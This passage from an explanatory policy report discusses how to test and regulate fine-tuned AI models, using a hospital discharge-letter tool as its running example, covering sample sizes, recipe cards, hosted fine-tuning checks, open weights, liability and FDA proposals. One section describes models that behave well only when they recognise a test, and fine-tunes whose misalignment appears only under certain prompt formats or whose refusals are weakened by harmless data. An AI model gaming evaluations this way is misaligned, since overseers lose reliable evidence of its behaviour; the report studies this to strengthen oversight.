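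Discharge letters are open-ended text, so the supplier can't certify them this way. It could instead turn each letter into a set of decisions, such as whether it lists every drug in the notes, whether each dose matches, and whether it mentions any outstanding blood test. Software or a second model could extract these answers from both versions' letters and count the differences. Usama and Qadir suggest summarising responses as decisions, but they haven't tested this on long text. They did find that anchored models changed only 1.6 to 3.4 per cent of short written answers to multiple-choice questions, and most of those versions passed. For letters, the supplier would first have to measure how often the old version's letters differ on these decisions when it runs twice on the same notes, and how often the extraction is wrong.

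### Approving a recipe or one trained model

Training runs with the same data and settings differ because random numbers determine such things as the order of the examples. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, published in October 2026, uses "recipe" to mean the base model, data, training settings and software, which is everything that goes into a run except that randomness. A trained model is one sample from the recipe.

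The researchers fine-tuned nine models to detect made-up answers, using four different amounts of training data. They ran each of the 36 combinations of model and data amount, or recipes, 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. They counted a run as a failure if its accuracy, averaged over true and made-up answers, was below 70 per cent. One recipe averaged 88.4 per cent even though 12 of its 59 runs failed, some of them doing little better than guessing. Most of its runs scored about 97 per cent. Approving recipes by their average accuracy would have passed 27 of the 36, and 15 of those 27 failed in more than one run in ten.

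The paper proposes a "recipe card" that reports failures instead of averages. Whoever runs the training fixes the pass mark, the acceptable failure rate and the number of runs beforehand. The card must then count every run, including any that the developer would rather discard, and give the highest failure rate that is still plausible. These three recipes had an acceptable failure rate of 10 per cent, and the card used 90 per cent confidence:

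| Recipe | Failed runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Claim established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 500 examples | 0 of 59 | 3.8% | Yes |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, 500 examples | 3 of 59 | 11.0% | No |
| RoBERTa-large, 2,000 examples | 12 of 59 | 28.6% | No |

The DeBERTa recipe failed in only 5 per cent of its runs, but 59 runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate above 10 per cent. More runs might show whether the rate is that high. The RoBERTa recipe needs changing.

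A regulator has to decide whether to approve a training recipe or a single trained model. Approving a recipe means accepting future models that the regulator will never see, but it learns little about the next model from approving a single one. Approving only the recipe would be weak for customer fine-tuning, because new data makes a new recipe. The BERT-base recipe never failed on its original task, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs when the researchers retrained on dialogues and in 5 of 29 when they retrained on summaries. Sample runs for a class of fine-tunes therefore have to vary the customers' data as well as the random seed.

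Each trained model still needs its own test before release, so recipe cards are most useful for deciding whether to open a class of fine-tunes at all. The runs are quick for small models. Training and automatically scoring 59 versions of a 14-billion-parameter model took about 2.6 hours. Having doctors mark letters from that many versions would cost far more than automatic scoring.

### How many tests are enough

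Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer to a share p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be 5 per cent or less, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The last column of this table gives the number needed if the plan allows one failure:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests with no failures | Tests with at most one failure |
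|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the number in the middle column. The plan has to specify beforehand which column applies. A supplier that runs 59 tests, sees one failure and continues to 93 has given itself two chances to pass, so it can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

The same formula works for requests and for training runs, but the two are easy to confuse, and evidence from one can't replace evidence from the other. If one trained model answers 59 requests without a failure, that supports a claim about how the model handles requests of that kind. Supporting a claim about the recipe takes repeated training runs, such as 59 that all produce acceptable models.

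The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. Fifty-nine rewordings of one question about insulin are closer to one test than to 59. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) points out that someone testing a closed model over the internet can start a fresh session for each request but cannot verify that the responses are statistically independent.

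A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good models. If the limit is 1 per cent, a fine-tune that fails on only 0.1 per cent of requests still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least one of 299 tests. The supplier will then want to try again, which creates another problem.

### When thousands of fine-tunes take the test

A test with 95 per cent confidence lets through up to 5 per cent of the models it should reject. If 1,000 unacceptable fine-tunes each take such a test, up to about 50 may pass:

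1,000 × 0.05 = 50

The figure is a maximum because it is calculated as if every one of them were only just unacceptable. With 299 tests and a limit of 1 per cent, a fine-tune that fails on 1 per cent of requests has a 5 per cent chance of passing. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, the chance drops to about 0.2 per cent. The unacceptable versions that pass are therefore mostly borderline, but a borderline failure rate is more serious when the failures are wrong doses than when they are misplaced headings.

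A regulator could demand a lower error rate. Cutting it from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would let one bad fine-tune pass instead of 50, but would take 688 tests instead of 299. About half of the good fine-tunes in the earlier example would also fail. A plan can avoid this by running more tests and allowing a few failures.

A supplier whose version fails can change the random seed and train another. If each unacceptable version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a supplier that trains 14 of them has a better than even chance that at least one passes. The plan should limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one, and the record should include the failures.

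**Checking too often.** Stopping a test as soon as the results look good enough raises the chance of wrongly certifying an update. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary 95 per cent limit after every five inputs and stopped at the first pass. This wrongly certified 33 per cent of updates whose leakage was right at the limit, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Statisticians have designed tests that stay valid however often the results are checked. One of these wrongly certified 3.3 per cent. For an update with no leakage, it needed about 172 inputs to certify a 2 per cent limit, slightly more than the 149 from the formula above.

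Small losses can also add up when each version is compared only with the last one. Feng and colleagues simulated a maker whose updates each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between sensitivity and specificity. Every update was within the 5-point margin, but after 20 of them, both measures would be 12.5 points lower. Comparing updates only with the original version did badly in another simulation, where the software first improved and later updates could undo the gains. The policies that worked required each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. They also gave the maker a fixed allowance of error to divide across a series of tests, so frequent updates made each test harder to pass.

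These guarantees assume that the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that controlling errors over a series of updates gets harder when the patients or the records change. For example, a hospital might start using a new letter template.

### Test sets that wear out

Good test cases are expensive, so developers reuse them, but repeated use gradually fits their software to the test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) studies ways to reuse medical test data safely.

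One remedy is for the tester to report only "pass" or "fail", which reveals much less to the developer than a score or a list of wrong answers would. The developer still learns something, so the statistical test has to become stricter over time.

Usama and Qadir work out how much stricter the test must be. If a supplier chooses among four candidates in every round and always uses the same test inputs, there are 64 possible histories by the third round, and the permitted error has to be divided by 64. The number of test inputs needed grows much more slowly. With the formula above, dividing a 5 per cent error by 64 raises the number for a 1 per cent limit from 299 to 712. Fresh inputs are simpler where they are easy to get, as in a busy hospital that writes enough letters to supply a new test set for each version.

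Refusal tests are harder to replace, because people have to write dangerous requests and agree on what counts as a refusal. A fine-tuning service may also run the same questions against thousands of customers' models. The service could keep a large private pool of questions, draw a different sample for each fine-tune and report only whether it passed. But a supplier told only that its version failed wouldn't know what to fix. A second, public set of practice questions would help.

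### Rare but severe harms

A supplier can't learn much about very rare failures from random testing. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Yet at that rate, a tool that drafts a million letters a year would make ten mistakes that would be fatal if no doctor caught them.

Weighting outcomes by severity doesn't solve this. Garcia-Lorite and Merino estimate expected loss by multiplying each outcome's observed frequency by its severity and adding the results. An outcome that never occurs in the sample therefore adds nothing to the total, however severe it would be. After 299 clean tests, a careful reviewer would enter 1 per cent for the worst outcome, the highest rate still plausible, but the total would then depend almost entirely on that guess.

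Testing the dangerous cases directly is more efficient. Some drugs are safe once a week but can kill if a patient takes them daily. Suppose such drugs appear in one letter in 2,000. If the supplier tests 299 of those letters and finds no mistakes, it can rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent among them. That is a rate of 1 in 200,000 across all letters, and random testing would need about 600,000 letters to show the same. The plan could also require ordinary software to compare every weekly drug in the letter with the notes, which would protect patients even when the model fails.

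Testing against a list of cases only works for dangers that someone has thought of, and nobody would have drawn up such a list for emergent misalignment. The leakage test helps here because it looks for any change, but it only works if the change appears in the traffic. Monitoring after release has to catch the harms that both methods miss.

### Tests that a model may recognise

The arithmetic holds only if a model behaves in use as it does in the test. If it responds differently to anything that looks like a test, 3,000 clean results are no better evidence of how it will behave in use than 59.

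This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The versions of GPT-4o that Dubiński and colleagues trained on diluted insecure code would have passed a standard test, because they misbehaved mainly when a prompt asked for code formatting. A model that recognised tests and deliberately behaved well during them would be harder to catch, since it could adapt to more than one format. Neither Usama and Qadir's experiments nor the recipe experiments tested for this.

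The best protection is to make the test hard to tell apart from ordinary work. Comparing the old and new versions on live traffic does this almost automatically, because the inputs are real. Dangerous requests seldom turn up in a hospital's letters, so testers have to write them. They can place these requests inside real notes, with the hospital's template and system prompt, and send them among other jobs at the usual times. If a version refuses 96 per cent of dangerous requests on a public benchmark and 70 per cent of similar ones hidden in hospital notes, the plan should use the lower figure.

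## What a fine-tuning service can enforce, and where downloadable weights escape

A test protects patients only if someone can keep a version that fails it from reaching them. A supplier that trains and runs its own model decides alone whether to withhold a failed version, perhaps while a hospital is waiting for it. On a hosted service, the AI company controls the computers that train the model and run it for doctors, so it can check along the way that the supplier is following the terms of its plan and stop the job if it isn't.

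### One job on a hosted service

Suppose the letters supplier wants to fine-tune a model for its second hospital. The entry on the permitted list fixes the base model, data, method and purpose, and requires a doctor to check every letter.

When the supplier opens an account, the service can ask what the tool is for and who will use it, request the hospital's contract as proof, and then offer only the class of fine-tunes that fits. AI companies already vet customers for some riskier products. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive cybersecurity that only customers on an allowlist can use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets approved businesses adjust content moderation on two of its Nova models, but not the controls that protect children and privacy, according to its *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content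 moderation settings* (2025). A service could similarly admit a toxicology laboratory to a class with fewer refusals. But a check at sign-up can't show whether the supplier later opens its tool to patients.

The service can enforce the data rule at upload, using software to count the letters, check their dates and look for documents that aren't discharge letters. It can also screen for harmful content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes a scan for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If the scan finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which category caused the failure.

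The letters supplier might not get that far on Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service, because the company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to upload legally protected information, including health information. Without a separate enterprise agreement, the supplier would have to train on invented letters, or perhaps on real ones after removing everything that could identify a patient.

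Before training starts, the service can limit the settings. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the number of passes, learning rate, batch size and random seed as settings customers can choose. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists passes, learning rate and adapter size. A plan could restrict each of these to a range. The letters entry requires training to start from the base model, but Microsoft and OpenAI both let customers train on top of an earlier fine-tune, so the service would also have to refuse jobs that start from the wrong model. For reinforcement learning, the service could hold the job until someone approves the grader. Google lets customers write a grader in Python and try it on sample prompts before training, so a reviewer could examine the code and the trial results.

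The company running the fine-tuning service also sees every run, so it can enforce a limit on attempts. A supplier that uses the service to train 14 versions and reports only the one that passed can't hide the other 13 from the company.

Tinker gives customers more freedom. They can use their own training loops and loss functions (the formulas that training tries to minimise), according to Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The supplier could therefore add the anchoring penalty that reduced leakage in Usama and Qadir's experiments, but Thinking Machines would have fewer fixed settings to check.

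After training, the service can run general safety tests. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, including hate, illicit acts and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks it if harmful answers are too frequent. Neither test is designed to find a wrong dose in a letter, and OpenAI tells customers to also evaluate the model for their own use. A plan would have to make the results of that evaluation a condition of release. It should also specify which version's results count, because both companies keep usable copies from the last three passes through the training data, and a supplier could otherwise test all three and choose the best.

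Nobody can use a fine-tuned model until the service deploys it. On Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform, an ordinary user can train a model but only an owner can deploy it, so the supplier could reserve deployment for whoever is responsible for safety. The service could refuse to deploy any version without a complete test record. Foundry also offers automatic deployment after training, which a plan would have to forbid or make conditional on the test results. The service can also lock the system prompt and filters at deployment. It can't make a doctor read the letters, but it could require the supplier's software to record a doctor's approval for each one.

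The job record can show the base model, data file, settings and test results. Microsoft stores only one result from its safety evaluation, whether the model was deployable. Hospitals will welcome the fact that it stores no training data for the evaluation, but an inspector would want the scores and the number of tests. The service could keep those without keeping the training data.

If something goes wrong later, the service can stop the model. Thinking Machines may suspend a customer immediately for breaking its use policy or creating a security risk. It may also monitor use but has no obligation to. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes fully automated monitoring of customers' versions of Nova, with no human access to inputs or outputs. On Bedrock, another Amazon service, the company may store or review inputs and outputs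 in limited circumstances, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Software that looks for harmful content would probably miss a letters tool that had started advising patients, because each conversation could look harmless. Doctors may rely on a tool that has to be switched off, so the plan should name an earlier accepted version to switch to.

### What the services offered in late 2026

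Some of these controls may not last, because companies are closing or replacing the services that have them. OpenAI's shutdown is the clearest case, and OpenAI gives no reason for it. Besides the dates in May 2026 and January 2027, OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a cutoff on 2 July 2026, when organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the right to train new ones. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and OpenAI scheduled that model and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on 23 October. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could test their models, to close on 30 November, so its last fine-tuning customers need another testing tool.

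Mistral AI, a French developer, marks its fine-tuning service as deprecated and no longer actively supported in *Fine-tuning API (legacy)*. It now offers Forge, a training platform for companies and governments that goes beyond light fine-tuning, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*.

Other companies have expanded their fine-tuning services. Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers in February 2026, according to davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) on Microsoft's Foundry blog. Google Cloud added supervised fine-tuning for two newer Gemini models, and in September it brought reinforcement learning to its web console. It also documents preference training in *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Thinking Machines opened Tinker to general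 use in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

| Company | Models and methods | Checks it describes | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; supervised and preference training | 13 safety categories after training | Closed to new customers; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini, GPT-5 in private preview, four open models; all three methods, depending on the model | Data scan before training and simulated conversations after it | Only owners can deploy |
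| Google | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, and open models such as Llama 3.1; all three methods, depending on the model | Optional evaluation with measures the customer picks | Training of the two newer models limited to two regions, in preview |
| Amazon | Nova models customised through Nova Forge | Automated abuse detection during use | Looser moderation only with approval |
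| Mistral AI | Its own models, through the old service | Advice to customers to run safety tests | Old service deprecated |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling and other open models; customers can write their own training loops | Right to monitor, with no obligation | No health data under the standard terms |

The companies also prohibit certain uses. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes a policy on what users may do from a policy on what the model will do, which a developer can implement by training the model to refuse. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals without changing the user's contract. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits, among other things, help with weapons, unlicensed medical advice, and fully automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as employment or healthcare. A recruitment tool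 that rejected applicants without human involvement would violate it. But a policy like this permits everything it doesn't prohibit, whereas a change plan sends anything it doesn't list to individual review.

### How these checks compare with a change plan

OpenAI's check after training comes closest to what the FDA asks of device makers. It publishes the categories, sets a pass mark for each one in advance and blocks models that fail. But its guide gives no figures for the pass marks or the number of test questions, so an outsider can't tell whether a pass rules out a failure rate of 10 per cent or of 0.1 per cent. OpenAI has good reason to keep the questions private, but much less reason to hide the pass marks, because telling customers that, say, 1 per cent of answers about self-harm may fail wouldn't reveal the questions.

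Microsoft's limits are also fixed in advance, and customers can't change them. A fixed limit can still miss a large deterioration. If the base model gives harmful answers to 0.2 per cent of questions and the limit is 2 per cent, a fine-tune could give harmful answers almost ten times as often and still pass. An FDA plan would instead compare the new version with the original. Microsoft doesn't charge for training runs that fail its safety checks, which is fair to customers but lets them keep trying cheaply until a version passes by luck.

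Customers may not know when the test changes. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had once passed now failed with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. One complaint is weak evidence, but it shows why a plan should give the test a version number. A device maker would generally have to ask the FDA before changing the test in its authorised plan.

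The biggest omission from these checks is the purpose of the fine-tune. OpenAI and Microsoft describe general safety tests that don't depend on whether a model will write discharge letters or children's stories. A supplier could pass them with a model meant for discharge letters, then use it to suggest diagnoses without triggering another test. No outside reviewer approves the checks either.

A service could fix most of this without new technology. It already has the job record and can block a model, so it would mainly need to record a purpose, publish its limits and compare each version with the base model. Testing the letters would still require the supplier and its doctors.

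### What data screening misses

A scan for hate or violence would miss a discharge letter that tells a patient to take a weekly drug every day, because the letter contains nothing openly hateful or violent. It would also miss the harmless examples that can weaken a model's refusals.

Screening can also reject good data. Hospital letters describe suicide attempts, assaults and sexual injuries, so a scan for self-harm, violence and sexual content might reject a legitimate archive. If the supplier deletes those letters to pass the scan, the model will have no examples of the cases where careful wording matters most. At least one OpenAI customer has reported that the fine-tuning service rejected a file that OpenAI's public moderation tool had accepted, so customers may not be able to check in advance whether their data will pass. A plan for medical data would need a scan that can distinguish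 describing harm from encouraging it.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so passing a screen can't be enough for approval.

Screening is still worthwhile because it is cheap and removes some bad data before anyone pays for training. The hospital is better able to find medical mistakes, since its staff may already read the letters and understand the doses.

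### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all of these controls and can't withdraw copies that others have made. For example, a Hugging Face repository with no connection to Thinking Machines hosts a copy of the company's model *Inkling* under the Apache 2.0 licence. That copy would stay online even if the original download were removed. Thinking Machines describes the release of weights as irreversible.

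A service that lets customers export the models it trains could hold each export until that version passes its checks. After the export, it couldn't lock the filters or suspend the model.

For very large models, a hosting company may still be able to enforce a plan. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory just to run the full version, for example on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. Most suppliers would rent those chips. Some hosts also fine-tune open models as a service, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers both full training and LoRA. Such a host could run the same checks on someone else's model. But a company that only rents out bare machines may not know what its customers are training, and many smaller open models can run on hardware a supplier could buy.

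Licences bind the people who accept them. Inkling's use policy covers modified versions and makes anyone who offers the model to others responsible for those users' compliance. It also forbids removing safeguards to do something the policy prohibits. Thinking Machines could try to enforce these terms in court if it learned of a breach, but it receives no job record that would reveal one. It is unclear how the policy fits with Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model without restricting how they use it. Someone who downloads an independent copy may see only the Apache licence. A supplier that sells to hospitals will probably follow the policy anyway, because it has a reputation and contracts to protect, but an anonymous user has much less reason to.

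**Checks before release** matter more for open weights because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own safety evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested their knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that these versions added no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

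This is a sensible way to test what happens when someone removes the safeguards, and a regulator could require it. But because the standard for comparison moves, each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, and the total increase could become large. The tests also cover only deliberate misuse, not whether an ordinary fine-tune will get doses right. Thinking Machines advises developers to evaluate Inkling for their own use, and not to use it for medical decisions without further fine-tuning, validation and human oversight. That leaves the supplier to do the testing that a hosted service could have required.

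**Rules for sellers and users** don't depend on who holds the weights. Once the EU's requirements apply, a company that sells a high-risk system there will have to assess it, whether it trained the model on Tinker or on its own hardware. An inspector can ask for the test results and, if the company has kept the weights, rerun the tests. But these rules don't cover every system. The letters tool is probably not high-risk, so if it were built on open weights, it might reach doctors without any outside check.

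### Whether strict hosting rules would drive customers away

Strict rules on hosted fine-tuning could push customers towards open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without any service checking the result. Open models are now close enough in quality to closed ones to make this a realistic option. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

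A fine-tuning customer may give up even less by switching to open weights, because hosted services don't always offer their newest models for training. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a supplier that leaves OpenAI for a recent open model may well get a better one. OpenAI's closure may push more customers towards open weights than a safety rule would.

The reply is that regulated companies gain little by leaving a hosted service. A company that sells a triage system has to show that the system works whichever model it uses, and with open weights the company would have to run tests that a hosted service might have run for it. This is convincing for medical devices and high-risk systems, but not for the letters supplier, which could escape the checks completely by moving to open weights.

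People who want a model without safeguards have good reason to choose open weights even if the hosted rules are mild, so stricter rules would change little for them. A hosted service is most at risk of losing honest companies outside the regulated sectors that can't wait long for approval. For them, speed probably matters more than how strict the limits are. An automatic test that takes an hour is unlikely to drive away a supplier that has spent weeks collecting letters, but a three-month review might.

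Hospitals could also reduce the incentive to leave hosted services by requiring results from the same tests from every supplier, whichever model it uses. A supplier using a hosted service could then submit the service's report, while one using open weights would have to pay for its own tests.

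## Who answers for a fine-tune, and what happens after release

Suppose the second hospital finds a discharge letter that tells a patient to take a weekly drug every day. The supplier chose the training letters, the base model's developer trained the adapter and runs it, and a doctor approved the letter. Someone now has to find the cause, warn the first hospital and decide whether to switch the tool off. A change plan should assign these tasks in advance, and who gets each one depends largely on who holds the permission to fine-tune.

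### Who could hold the permission

The model's developer could hold the approval, applying once for a whole class of fine-tunes and answering for every version its customers train. The regulator would then deal with only a few large companies. But the developer would be answering for letters it can't judge, in hospitals it has no contact with, and its safest response would be to permit very little.

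If the supplier holds the permission, responsibility falls on the company that knows what a good letter looks like and earns money from the tool. With open weights, there may be no one else who could hold it. But on a hosted service, the supplier can't stop the developer from changing the base model. The regulator would also have to supervise thousands of permission holders.

A shared permission looks better for hosted models. The developer would answer for the base model, the general safety tests and notice of any change to the service. The supplier would answer for the data, the declared purpose, the tests on letters and the tool's performance in the hospital. Some faults would still involve both. If training on harmless letters weakens the model's refusals, the supplier's data caused the fault, but perhaps only the developer has the tests to find it. Because each company may otherwise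 assume that the other has checked, the plan has to name one party for each test and make release depend on all the results.

### The case for and against regulating downstream developers

Williams and colleagues describe the possible benefits of placing legal duties directly on companies that modify someone else's model. A regulator could act against a risky fine-tune without waiting for the original developer to do so. Well-meaning suppliers would know what the law expects of them. Even a light duty to register would show regulators who is fine-tuning which models. Direct rules would also close a loophole, because a developer barred from training on certain data could otherwise set up a subsidiary to do it.

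The main argument against this is the number of companies involved. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and some would leave the market, while others would ignore the rules because they expect nobody to check. There may also be too few experts to write or review safety cases for so many models. A supplier with limited access to a model can't easily meet a duty to find its weaknesses.

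There is also little evidence of harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a downstream developer causing concrete harm, though they note that it is hard to prove a modification was the cause.

Placing all the duties on the original developer would keep the regime small, and many developers already monitor and restrict what their customers do. But a regulator might then be unable to act directly against a harmful fine-tune. Developers might also ban fine-tuning, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they monitor them, which would create a privacy problem for a hospital.

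Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance first, then duties on original developers, and direct duties on a small group of downstream developers only if harm continues. A company would fall into that group if it modified a model that the law already covers and either significantly altered the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or had another reason to believe that the risk could be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer. It would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the increase.

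The word "knowingly" gives suppliers a reason not to test. A supplier that tests its fine-tune and finds fewer refusals knows that the safeguards have weakened, but it can claim ignorance if it never tests. A change plan removes this incentive by requiring the test before release. The proposal also targets severe risks from powerful models, so it would probably not cover a tool that gets doses wrong.

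### How aviation approves a third party's modification

Williams and colleagues find a closer precedent for the two-company problem in aviation. In the US and the EU, an aircraft needs a type certificate before commercial use. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, whether or not it built the aircraft, must obtain a supplemental type certificate. For example, a firm that designs winglets, the upturned wing tips that save fuel, for another company's plane must test and document how they affect the plane's performance and safety. The authority then approves both the winglets and their effect on the original design.

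The procedure also depends on the size of the change. Aviation authorities treat a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance, strength or reliability. They may require a new type certificate for a very extensive change, such as a fundamental redesign of the flight control software.

Applied to fine-tuning, this would let the letters supplier hold its own approval, tied to one base model. It would also require tests of the complete fine-tuned model, including behaviour unrelated to letters.

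The comparison has limits, one being that no regulator certifies base models. The winglet firm can also fit the same design to every plane of that type, whereas the supplier trains a different adapter for each hospital, so a certificate for fine-tunes would have to cover a training recipe and a set of tests instead of a finished part. And a hosting company can replace a model overnight, while an aircraft stays as it is until someone works on it.

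### Liability when a fine-tune causes harm

A supplier can follow its plan exactly and still owe an injured patient compensation, because tort law, the general law on compensation for harm, requires everyone to take reasonable care. Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer may find its risks easier to foresee, because it modifies the model for a known field. A company that trains a model on drug lists, for example, can foresee dosing errors. The contract between supplier and developer may include an indemnity, in which one promises to cover the other's losses. The indemnity determines which company pays, but the patient did not sign the contract and can still sue either company.

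Hacker and Holweg would leave many of the dangers in a company's own product to liability law. In the EU, that approach would depend largely on the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The supplier sells the letters tool under its own name, so it is liable as the manufacturer whether or not it fine-tuned the model. The developer may also be liable if the base model was a defective component.

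A company also becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. If product safety law sets no threshold for "substantial", the directive uses a test much like the Blue Guide's. Training compute is not part of that test, so a fine-tune far below the AI Act's one-third threshold could still make its author liable.

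Advance approval could change who is liable. Under the directive, a modification that the manufacturer authorises is within its control. A developer that publishes a list of permitted fine-tunes and tests each version has arguably authorised those that pass, and may remain liable for them. A developer that only makes fine-tuning possible has a better argument that it authorised nothing. The law may therefore discourage the supervision that a change plan needs, and developers will probably ask for indemnities or insurance in return for providing it.

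**The gap below the threshold** is mainly a lack of evidence. The AI Act gives the maker of a small fine-tune no duties as a model provider, so if its product is not high-risk either, it may never have tested the model or kept records. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements, but few or none apply to this supplier. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, but this company may have no test results to disclose. A change plan would help an injured patient because it requires those records.

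The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A professor falsely accused of misconduct by a publisher's fine-tuned model, or a job applicant unfairly rejected by a model, would normally have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

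US device regulators have begun to consider products that one company builds on another's model. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper with 26 questions. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to use the approaches it describes.

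The FDA has little experience with such devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions a borderline case, UpDoc, which combines a language model that talks to the user with an underlying fixed protocol. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025.

The agency would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, not just the general-purpose foundation model it is built on. It would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Benchmark tests would cover up to ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, staying within scope and calculating doses. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic clinical conditions. After a change, the maker could rerun the benchmarks and compare the results.

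In Question 22, the FDA asks which changes makers could handle within their own quality systems, without a submission. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the range under consideration, from an internal record to FDA authorisation before the change, with PCCPs as one mechanism for anticipated changes. For fine-tunes, the answer should probably depend on test results as well as the type of change. Williams and colleagues describe a useful middle category in EU and UK medicines law, under which companies may make minor changes to a drug and notify the authority. Major changes need approval first. If AI devices had a similar category, the regulator would see how often products change, and makers would not have to wait for approval of minor changes.

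A medical device can behave differently even when its maker has changed nothing, because another company has updated the AI model inside it. In Question 24, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate such updates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives contracts and technical controls as examples. A contract can fix the model version and require notice of changes, but a developer with millions of customers may not negotiate with a small device maker.

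A supplier can use a technical control without the developer's agreement. In October 2024, Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, asked the FDA whether rerunning a fixed test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change. Such a test would catch large changes in whatever it covers, once the supplier has measured how much the answers normally vary. If the drug lists usually change in two or three of 200 stored cases from one night to the next, changes in 15 would be a good reason to call the developer.

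The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model developer would give the agency confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the file would include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients and commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

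A master file would let a regulator see both companies' information about a fine-tuned product. But the supplier might never see the file, so it couldn't count on using it to design its own tests. If the developer promised only the FDA that it would give notice, the supplier couldn't easily enforce that promise, so the contract should include it too. Developers also might not take part. In Question 25, the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

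### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring after it

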